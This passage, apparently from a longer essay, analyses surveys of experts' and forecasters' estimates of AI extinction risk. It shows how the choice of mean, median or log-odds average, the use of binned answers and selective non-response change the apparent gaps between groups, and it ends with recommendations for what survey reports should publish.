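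| | ESPAI as answered | ESPAI in bins | Harvard, before the talk | Ratio without bins for ESPAI | Ratio with both in bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 16.2% | about 18% | 50.5% | 3.1 | 2.8 |
| Median | 5% | 12.5% | 50% | 10 | 4 |
| Log-odds average | about 4% | about 11% | about 50% | 12 | 4.5 |

The ESPAI log-odds average in the first column counts zeros as one in a million, and the Harvard one is a rough estimate from answers centred near 50%. Binning the same answers hardly affects the mean but more than doubles the median and the log-odds average. The format could therefore account for most of the apparent tenfold difference in medians, although a fourfold difference would remain. Bins also remove the problem of zeros, but only by hiding how low the lowest estimates are.

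Binned medians also distort comparisons over time. After the talk, the median moved up one bin, from a midpoint of 50% to one of 70%, while the mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Six in ten respondents hadn't changed their answer, a third had moved up and 7% had moved down. The share at 40% or higher grew from 57% to 65%. The median did rise 20 points, but the mean describes the size of the shift better here.

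### The same question at the same time

Superforecasters and AI experts in the XPT answered the same extinction question in the same format, with the same deadline, so differences between their averages can't come from the wording. Grilo (2024), in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, used the raw data to calculate the mean, median and log-odds average for all the tournament's forecasters together, but not for each group. Each group's median is known, and its mean and log-odds average can be approximated.

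Each group's mean can be estimated by assuming that the estimates above its median are spread as widely as those above the median of the whole tournament. The tournament's 95th percentile is 4.1 log-odds units above its median, which corresponds to a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2.5. Centring this curve on each group's median gives a mean of about 3.6% for superforecasters and 13% for AI experts. The lower half of the curve hardly affects these means.

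The log-odds averages depend heavily on the lower half of the estimates. Of the 29 AI experts, 27 gave estimates spread fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale from one in a thousand to near certainty. The other two gave far lower estimates, and counting each as one in a million gives the AI experts a log-odds average of about 2%. If the other experts' log-odds averages are at or slightly below their medians, subtracting all the experts from Grilo's total leaves an average between 0.1% and 0.2% for the superforecasters who didn't answer zero.

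| AI extinction by 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | about 3.6% | about 13% | 9 | between 3 and 4 |
| Median | 0.38% | 3% | 2.6 | 8 |
| Log-odds average | 0.1% to 0.2% | about 2% | under 2 | 10 to 20 |

The ratio between experts' and superforecasters' estimates is largest with log-odds averages and smallest with means, but the order reverses when the gap is measured in percentage points. Six superforecasters answered zero, and counting those answers as one in a million would raise the ratio between log-odds averages to roughly 20 or 30. Depending on the average and how zeros are treated, it can be fair to say that experts in the same tournament were a few times or twenty times more worried than superforecasters.

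Grilo's figures also allow exact comparisons between different risks judged by largely the same people. The figures are for annual extinction risk from 2023 to 2100 and exclude zeros.

| How many times higher AI risk is than | Mean | Median | Log-odds average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear risk | 5.8 | 10 | 5.8 |
| Natural risk, excluding pathogens | 14 | 200 | 117 |

AI's estimated share of total extinction risk also depends on the average used, at 73% by means, 45% by medians and 40% by log-odds averages. The mean is preferable here because, if each person's total is the sum of their estimates for separate causes, the mean of the totals equals the sum of the means. Medians and log-odds averages don't generally have this property. The sum is only approximate in Grilo's data, because slightly different groups of people answered each question and a few had no usable estimate once zeros were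 removed.

The Forecasting Research Institute avoided the problem in LEAP by dividing each expert's estimate for AI by the same expert's estimate for all causes before taking the median. AI's median share was 67% with rapid progress and about 30% with slow progress. With rapid progress, dividing the median for AI by the median for all causes (10% by 15%) also gives 67%, but the results of the two calculations can differ considerably.

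### When the ranking reverses

The choice of average can also determine which of two groups looks more worried. Suppose two surveys with identical questions each receive five answers.

| | Answers | Mean | Median | Log-odds average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey A | 1%, 1%, 2%, 3%, 80% | 17.4% | 2% | 4.6% |
| Survey B | 6%, 8%, 10%, 12%, 14% | 10% | 10% | 9.6% |

Survey A has the higher mean, because of one person's estimate, and survey B has the higher median and log-odds average. If the two people who answered 1% hadn't replied to survey A, its mean would be 28.3%, its median 3% and its log-odds average 12.0%. Survey A would then also have the higher log-odds average, but B would still have the higher median.

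In a closely similar real case, the language models that Kauk questioned had a higher median than the ESPAI researchers, 10.0% against 5%, but a lower mean, 10.2% against 16.2%. The models' log-odds average is also higher, at between 9% and 10% compared with about 4% for the researchers if zeros count as one in a million. The 10% in Kauk's title sounds alarming to a reader who remembers the researchers' median and mildly reassuring to one who remembers their mean.

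Reversals like these can occur only when the two distributions cross, meaning that each group's answers are higher than the other's at some percentiles. The researchers' answers are lower than the models' at the low percentiles and much higher at the high ones. The Summit's answers are above ESPAI's at the lower quartile (14% against 1%), the median and the upper quartile (50% against 20%). They are lower only at the very top, because a few researchers answered 100%. All three averages are higher for the Summit's attendees, so the choice of average changes only the size of the gap.

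### A mean against a median

Comparing one survey's mean with another's median is worse than using the same average for both. ESPAI's mean is 3.2 times its own median, so two surveys with answers identical to ESPAI's would appear to differ about threefold if one were summarized by its mean and the other by its median.

| Summit figure | ESPAI figure | Apparent ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Median, 25% | Mean, 16.2% | 1.5 |
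| Mean, 34.1% | Mean, 16.2% | 2.1 |
| Median, 25% | Median, 5% | 5 |
| Mean, 34.1% | Median, 5% | 6.8 |

A writer could truthfully quote the first pair of numbers to play down the difference, or the last pair to exaggerate it. It is also easy to do either by accident, since reports and news stories often give a single "average" without saying which kind it is.

Comparing one survey's mean with another's median can hide a gap between them. In ESPAI's 2022 wave, the question about extinction or disempowerment through loss of control over AI had a mean of 20.5%. The specialists surveyed in 2021 had a median of 20% on the question about too little safety research. Comparing these two figures makes the specialists look no more worried than other AI researchers. But the specialists' mean was about one and a half times as high (30% against 20.5%), and their median was twice as high (20% against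 10%). It is unclear how much of this difference reflects opinion, because the specialists were asked about a future "drastically less" valuable than it could have been, which is an easier condition to meet than extinction.

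## Can a published average be checked for selection?

When people with low estimates are missing, the ratio of the mean to the median usually shrinks. If the original estimates were symmetric in log-odds, the log-odds average is also above the median. Readers can check published figures for these two signs of selection, but both also appear in groups with nobody missing.

### The ratio of mean to median

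In the worked population (centred on 2%, with a spread of 2), the mean is 3.6 times the median. The ratio falls to 2.2 if everyone below 1% is missing, and to 1.3 if everyone below 10% is. Published surveys seem to follow the same pattern. The ratio is 3.2 in ESPAI, whose organisers wrote to every author they could reach, 1.4 at the Summit on Existential Security, which people attended by invitation, and 1.0 for the Harvard audience, who had chosen to hear a talk about extinction.

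But the ratio also shrinks as a group's centre gets closer to 50%. On a bell curve centred on 50%, the high and low estimates balance, so the mean is also 50%, however wide the spread. The next table compares each survey with a bell curve that has the same median, a spread of 2 and nobody missing.

| | Median | Mean | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI | 5% | 16.2% | 3.2 |
| Complete bell curve | 5% | 13.4% | 2.7 |
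| Summit | 25% | 34.1% | 1.4 |
| Complete bell curve | 25% | 33.9% | 1.4 |
| Harvard, before the talk | 50% | 50.5% | 1.0 |
| Complete bell curve | 50% | 50% | 1.0 |

The complete bell curves reproduce the fall from ESPAI to Harvard without any selection. A group who had all weighed the arguments and settled around 25% would have about the same ratio as the Summit, and so would the most worried part of a much larger, calmer group.

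The ratio of mean to median also has a maximum, which falls as the median rises. Half the people are at or below the median and nobody can exceed 100%, so the mean is at most halfway between the median and 100%. The ratio can therefore reach 10.5 for a median of 5%, but only 2.5 for a median of 25% and 1.5 for a median of 50%. The Harvard ratio was bound to be low, and the binned answers make it imprecise.

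Agreement among the estimates also lowers the ratio. It was only 1.02 for the language models that Kauk questioned, even though their estimates centred on about 10%, far from 50%. Truncation can't be the reason, because Kauk picked the models from a catalogue by their descriptions, without knowing their estimates.

A high ratio doesn't rule out selection either. In the population with a spread of 4, the mean is more than nine times the median before anyone is removed, and still twice the median when everyone below 1% is missing. Selection could likewise have lowered ESPAI's ratio to 3.2 from a much higher value. To interpret it, we would need to know the ratio among all the researchers invited, which is as unknown as their average.

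### Skew in log-odds

Skew is more promising as a test because moving a group's centre doesn't affect it. On a symmetric curve, the lower and upper quartiles (the values with a quarter of the answers below and above them) are equally far from the median. Cutting off the low end brings the lower quartile closer to the median than the upper one. A standard measure, with all three values in log-odds, is

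quartile skew = (upper quartile + lower quartile − 2 × median) / (upper quartile − lower quartile).

Quartile skewness is 0 for a symmetric group and positive if the upper half is more spread out. For a truncated bell curve, it depends only on the share of people missing. In the worked population, it rises to +0.12 when estimates below 1% are missing, +0.19 when those below 10% are missing and +0.23 when those below 50% are missing. It stays below about +0.26 however high the cut-off is.

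The Summit's lower quartile, median and upper quartile are 14%, 25% and 50%, or −1.82, −1.10 and 0 in log-odds. Its quartile skew is (0 − 1.82 + 2.20)/1.82, or about +0.21. ESPAI's general question, with quartiles near 1% and 20% and a median of 5%, has a skew of about −0.03. The published summaries of the pooled XPT answers don't include quartiles, but the same formula with the 5th and 95th percentiles gives −0.39. The log-odds average of the XPT answers is also below their median, at 0.45% against 1.0%, whereas truncation would put it above.

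These results fit what we know about recruitment, since the Summit was the most selective of the three. But there are other explanations for each result.

People tend to give round numbers, and that alone can change the sign of the skew. The Summit's skew would have been −0.07 if its median had been 30% instead of 25%, and +0.53 if its median had been 20%. ESPAI's skew would also have changed sign if its lower quartile had been 2% instead of 1%, going from −0.03 to +0.24, which is more than the Summit's actual skew.

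The Summit sample is also small. If 59 people's answers were drawn from a symmetric bell curve, their quartile skew would have a standard error of about 0.18, so chance alone would often produce a skew as large as +0.21.

We also don't know that opinion was symmetric before selection. The XPT's long lower tail suggests that it may not have been. Removing low estimates from a population with such a tail would first shorten the tail and bring the skew closer to zero, so a symmetric sample could be heavily selected. The XPT's negative skew is evidence against a sharp cut at the low end, but it doesn't show that the forecasters were a fair sample. People with high estimates may be missing, and pooling superforecasters with experts could also have lengthened the lower tail.

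The test is also weak because it mostly detects sharp cuts. If the chance of inclusion rises with a power of the odds, a bell curve stays a bell curve with zero skew, however strong the selection. Selection on a related trait is almost as hard to detect. *Moments of the doubly truncated selection elliptical distributions* (2020) describes the general case, in which people enter a sample because one quantity falls in some range and the analyst studies another. If the two quantities have a symmetric joint distribution, selection makes the second one skewed.

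The skew can be tiny, though. Suppose interest in AI safety correlates at 0.5 with people's log-odds, and only the more interested half of the population in the worked example replies. The log-odds average more than doubles, from 2.0% to 4.3%, but the quartile skew is less than 0.01. If the half with the higher estimates replied instead, the skew would be +0.14.

### Different populations, identical replies

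More answers of the same kind would shrink the standard error, but they wouldn't solve the main problem. The number of people who reply with a given estimate is the number who hold it multiplied by their response rate, and a survey shows only the product. In the invented example below, 1,000 people receive an invitation and 100 reply. The last three columns show different populations that would each produce exactly these replies.

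| Estimate | Replies | Population A | Population B | Population C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 25 | 250 | 625 | 100 |
| 5% | 30 | 300 | 250 | 200 |
| 20% | 25 | 250 | 100 | 300 |
| 60% | 20 | 200 | 25 | 400 |
| **Mean** | 18.8% | 18.8% | 5.4% | 31.1% |
| **Median** | 5% | 5% | 1% | 20% |
| **Log-odds average** | 9.1% | 9.1% | 2.3% | 21.4% |

In population A, everyone is equally likely to reply. In B, 4% of people who estimate the risk at 1% reply, compared with 80% of those who estimate it at 60%. In C, worried people are less likely to reply, and response rates fall from 25% among people with the lowest estimates to 5% among those with the highest. The replies and the overall response rate are the same in all three, so no statistic calculated from them can be evidence for one population over another.

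Statisticians call this a failure of identification. *Instrument, Variable and Model Selection with Nonignorable Nonresponse* (2025) credits James Robins and Ya'acov Ritov with showing in 1997 that it can arise when an analyst restricts neither the shape of the population nor the response rule. Restricting one of them doesn't always help. Morikawa, Kano and Sugasawa (2026) point out in *On Ignorability Beyond Missing at Random* that two bell-curve populations can leave the same observed data even if one is missing answers selectively and the other at random. Gradual selection gives a simple example. A sample centred on 5.3% with a spread of 2 could be a complete population, but it could equally come from a population centred on 2% with k = 0.25, or from one centred on 0.7% with k = 0.5.

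If we assume a bell curve and a sharp cut-off, we can in principle estimate the original population, but the estimate is too fragile to rely on. The next table shows what the original population would have been if different shares of it were missing, calculated from the Summit's median and interquartile range.

| Share missing from below | Original centre | Original spread | Middle half of the answers left |
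|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 1.3 | 12% to 45% |
| Half | 7% | 2.2 | 13% to 49% |
| Nine-tenths | 0.1% | 3.5 | 14% to 50% |

The Summit's middle half runs from 14% to 50%, so the last row fits best. That row would make the attendees the most worried tenth of a population whose median is one in a thousand. It also implies a cut-off of 8.6%, but someone at the Summit answered 5%. The first row is off by only two points at one end and five at the other, which a few attendees rounding differently could explain. The 59 answers are therefore compatible with original medians that differ 250-fold.

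### Data from outside the sample

In *Selection in Surveys*, Dutz, Huitfeldt and colleagues linked a labour market survey to official records on the full population. Participants differed greatly from non-participants, even after correcting for observable characteristics, and nobody could have detected this from the survey answers alone. ESPAI's demographic comparison is therefore less reassuring.

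No register of catastrophe estimates exists, but Dutz and colleagues also test for bias by randomising the payment they offer for taking part. Suppose 10% of an unpaid group reply, with a mean estimate of 18%, and 15% of a paid group reply, with a mean of 16%. If everyone who would reply for nothing would also reply for money, the payment brought in an extra 5% of people, whose mean estimate is (15 × 16% − 10 × 18%)/5, or 12%. The people who reply only when paid are therefore less worried than those who reply for nothing, and those who refuse even when paid may be less worried still. If the two groups had the same mean, selection by opinion would look less likely.

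Grace and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind in 2023. They offered a $50 reward to 5% of their addresses and no reward to another 5%, then extended the reward to everybody when the paid group replied more often. Comparing the two groups' catastrophe estimates from before that change would be a useful but weak check. Each group had about 1,000 addresses, so a 15% response rate, with half the respondents seeing the general extinction question, would give about 70 answers per group. The difference between the two means would have a standard error of about four percentage points, so only a gap of eight points or more would be clearly distinguishable from chance.

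Evidence from late replies is easier to get. *A Nonresponse Bias Correction using Nonrandom Followup* (2024) corrects for non-response using only respondents' data. It projects the trend from early to late respondents onto people who never answer. ESPAI's organisers sent at least four reminders, so there should be a trend to look for. But Dutz and colleagues found that payments and reminders changed the make-up of their sample in opposite directions. If reluctance isn't a single scale, people who reply to a fourth reminder may be a poor guide to those who never reply.

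Researchers can also follow up with a small random sample of the people who declined. Müller and Bostrom got only three answers this way. One person's date for a 50% chance of human-level AI was nine years earlier than the mean for their group but 55 years later than its median, so the direction of the apparent bias depended on whether the answer was compared with the mean or the median.

Another option is to repeat a question already asked of a broader sample. The organisers of the Harvard event did this by asking whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 93% of the audience agreed before the talk, compared with 70% of American voters in 2023 and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. If the voters represent the population, people who agreed were (93/70)/(7/30), or nearly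 six times, as likely to end up in the sample as people who didn't. Using the undergraduates instead gives a factor of about 20. Opinion may have shifted by 2026, and only four of the 89 people in the main analysis were undergraduates, so neither factor measures selection, but both suggest it was strong. Reweighting the audience to match either group would hardly work, since the six or so people who didn't agree would have to represent 30% or 60% of the population.

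The Harvard organisers also hold answers from 40 people who took the first survey but not the second. Comparing these with the first answers of the 89 who took both would show whether opinion affected who dropped out. A university could run a longer version of this test by asking all its computer science students for a catastrophe estimate, then checking what those who later joined AI safety organisations had said as students. Selection would explain their high estimates if they had already said 20% when their classmates said 3%, but if they had also said 3%, they changed their minds later.

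A small random sample with a high response rate would probably do the most to settle the argument. If 160 of 200 randomly chosen researchers replied, the worst-case limits on the mean for those 200 would be 20 points apart, compared with 85 for ESPAI, and the usual standard error would be only about two points. AI Impacts says that paying its respondents cost about $100,000, which would be enough to offer 200 people $500 each. Even that might not persuade four in five to reply, since only 15% did when the reward was $50.

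### How many people would have to be missing?

Without such data, a reader can still ask how much selection would change a conclusion. *Nonparametric inference about mean functionals of nonignorable nonresponse data* (2021) recommends treating results based on an assumed amount of selection as a sensitivity analysis until someone has checked the assumption.

Take the Summit's 59 answers, and suppose that some people who put the risk at 0.1% are missing. How many would it take to bring each average down to 5%, the median in ESPAI? For the mean, the number is

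59 × (34.1 − 5) / (5 − 0.1) = 350.

The log-odds average needs the same formula with every figure in log-odds. The Summit's average isn't published, but the estimate from its quartiles is about 31%, or −0.80. The target of 5% is −2.94 and the missing estimate of 0.1% is −6.91, so the number is

59 × (−0.80 + 2.94) / (−2.94 + 6.91) = 32.

Nobody at the Summit answered below 5%, so adding 58 missing people who would have answered 0.1% would lower the median to the lowest published answer, the middle one of 117. Adding two more would lower it to 0.1%.

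| Estimate of each missing person | Mean | Median | Log-odds average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 429 | 58 | 77 |
| 0.1% | 350 | 58 | 32 |
| 1 in a million | 343 | 58 | 12 |
| 1 in a billion | 343 | 58 | 7 |

Lowering the mean takes the most missing people because each one only dilutes it. To cut it to about a seventh, the group must grow about sevenfold, and it hardly matters whether the added people say 0.1% or one in a billion. Lowering the median takes roughly one missing person for each person present, as long as the missing people's estimates are below 5%. Lowering the log-odds average takes fewer people the more extreme their estimates are. Seven people at one in a billion would outweigh 59 leaders in AI safety, which will seem absurd to anyone who doubts that such numbers mean much.

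Whether these people exist depends on whom the average is supposed to represent. If it represents leaders in AI safety, even 32 missing leaders at 0.1% are implausible, because none of the 59 who published an answer went below 5%. Among AI researchers, 350 people at 0.1% or lower would be unsurprising, since ESPAI's organisers contacted more than 18,000 and at least one respondent in twenty answered roughly zero. The calculation shows only how much the published average would have to be diluted for a claim to hold. It can't replace a survey of the wider group, because a fair sample of researchers would also add people at 5%, 10% and 50%.

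To adapt the calculation to another survey, a reader needs the number of answers and the average being checked. For the median, the number of missing people is about the number of answers above the target minus the number below it, and most reports don't include enough detail to work this out.

### What a survey should publish

A report on catastrophe estimates should give both quartiles as well as the median, because the width of the middle half doesn't determine the skew. Grace and colleagues give that width as 19 points for ESPAI's general question. Quartiles of 1% and 20% are a likely guess only because people like round numbers. Quartiles of 3% and 22% are also 19 points apart, but they would make the skew +0.52 instead of about zero.

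A report should publish all three averages together, with the exact question and deadline. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of its 2026 forecasts, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, gives medians, so a reader can't tell whether the group included a few very worried experts or a long tail of unworried ones. The log-odds average also needs a note on how many people answered exactly 0% or 100% and how the analyst treated those answers. In ESPAI, that treatment alone determines whether the log-odds average is above or below the median.

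Publishing anonymised answers makes most of this unnecessary, because readers can calculate whatever they like. Grace and colleagues have published the anonymised answers to ESPAI, along with the full set of questions. For a group as small as the Summit's, individual answers might identify people, so a table of counts by range would be a reasonable substitute.

None of these figures describes the people who are absent, so the report should also state who was invited, how the organisers chose them, how many replied and how many let their answers be published. It doesn't need to name anyone. ESPAI invited everyone with a findable address who had published at one of six venues in 2022, a rule precise enough for someone else to rebuild the list. The Summit's organisers don't say how many people they invited or how many attendees withheld consent, so nobody can calculate a response rate.

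Reporting for the 2021 survey of AI safety specialists was better on this point and took very little effort. *Predict responses to the "existential risk from AI" survey* gave the questions, the methods, the number of people who had received the survey and the number who had replied. It appeared about six days before the results, so readers could judge the sample before they knew which side the results would support.
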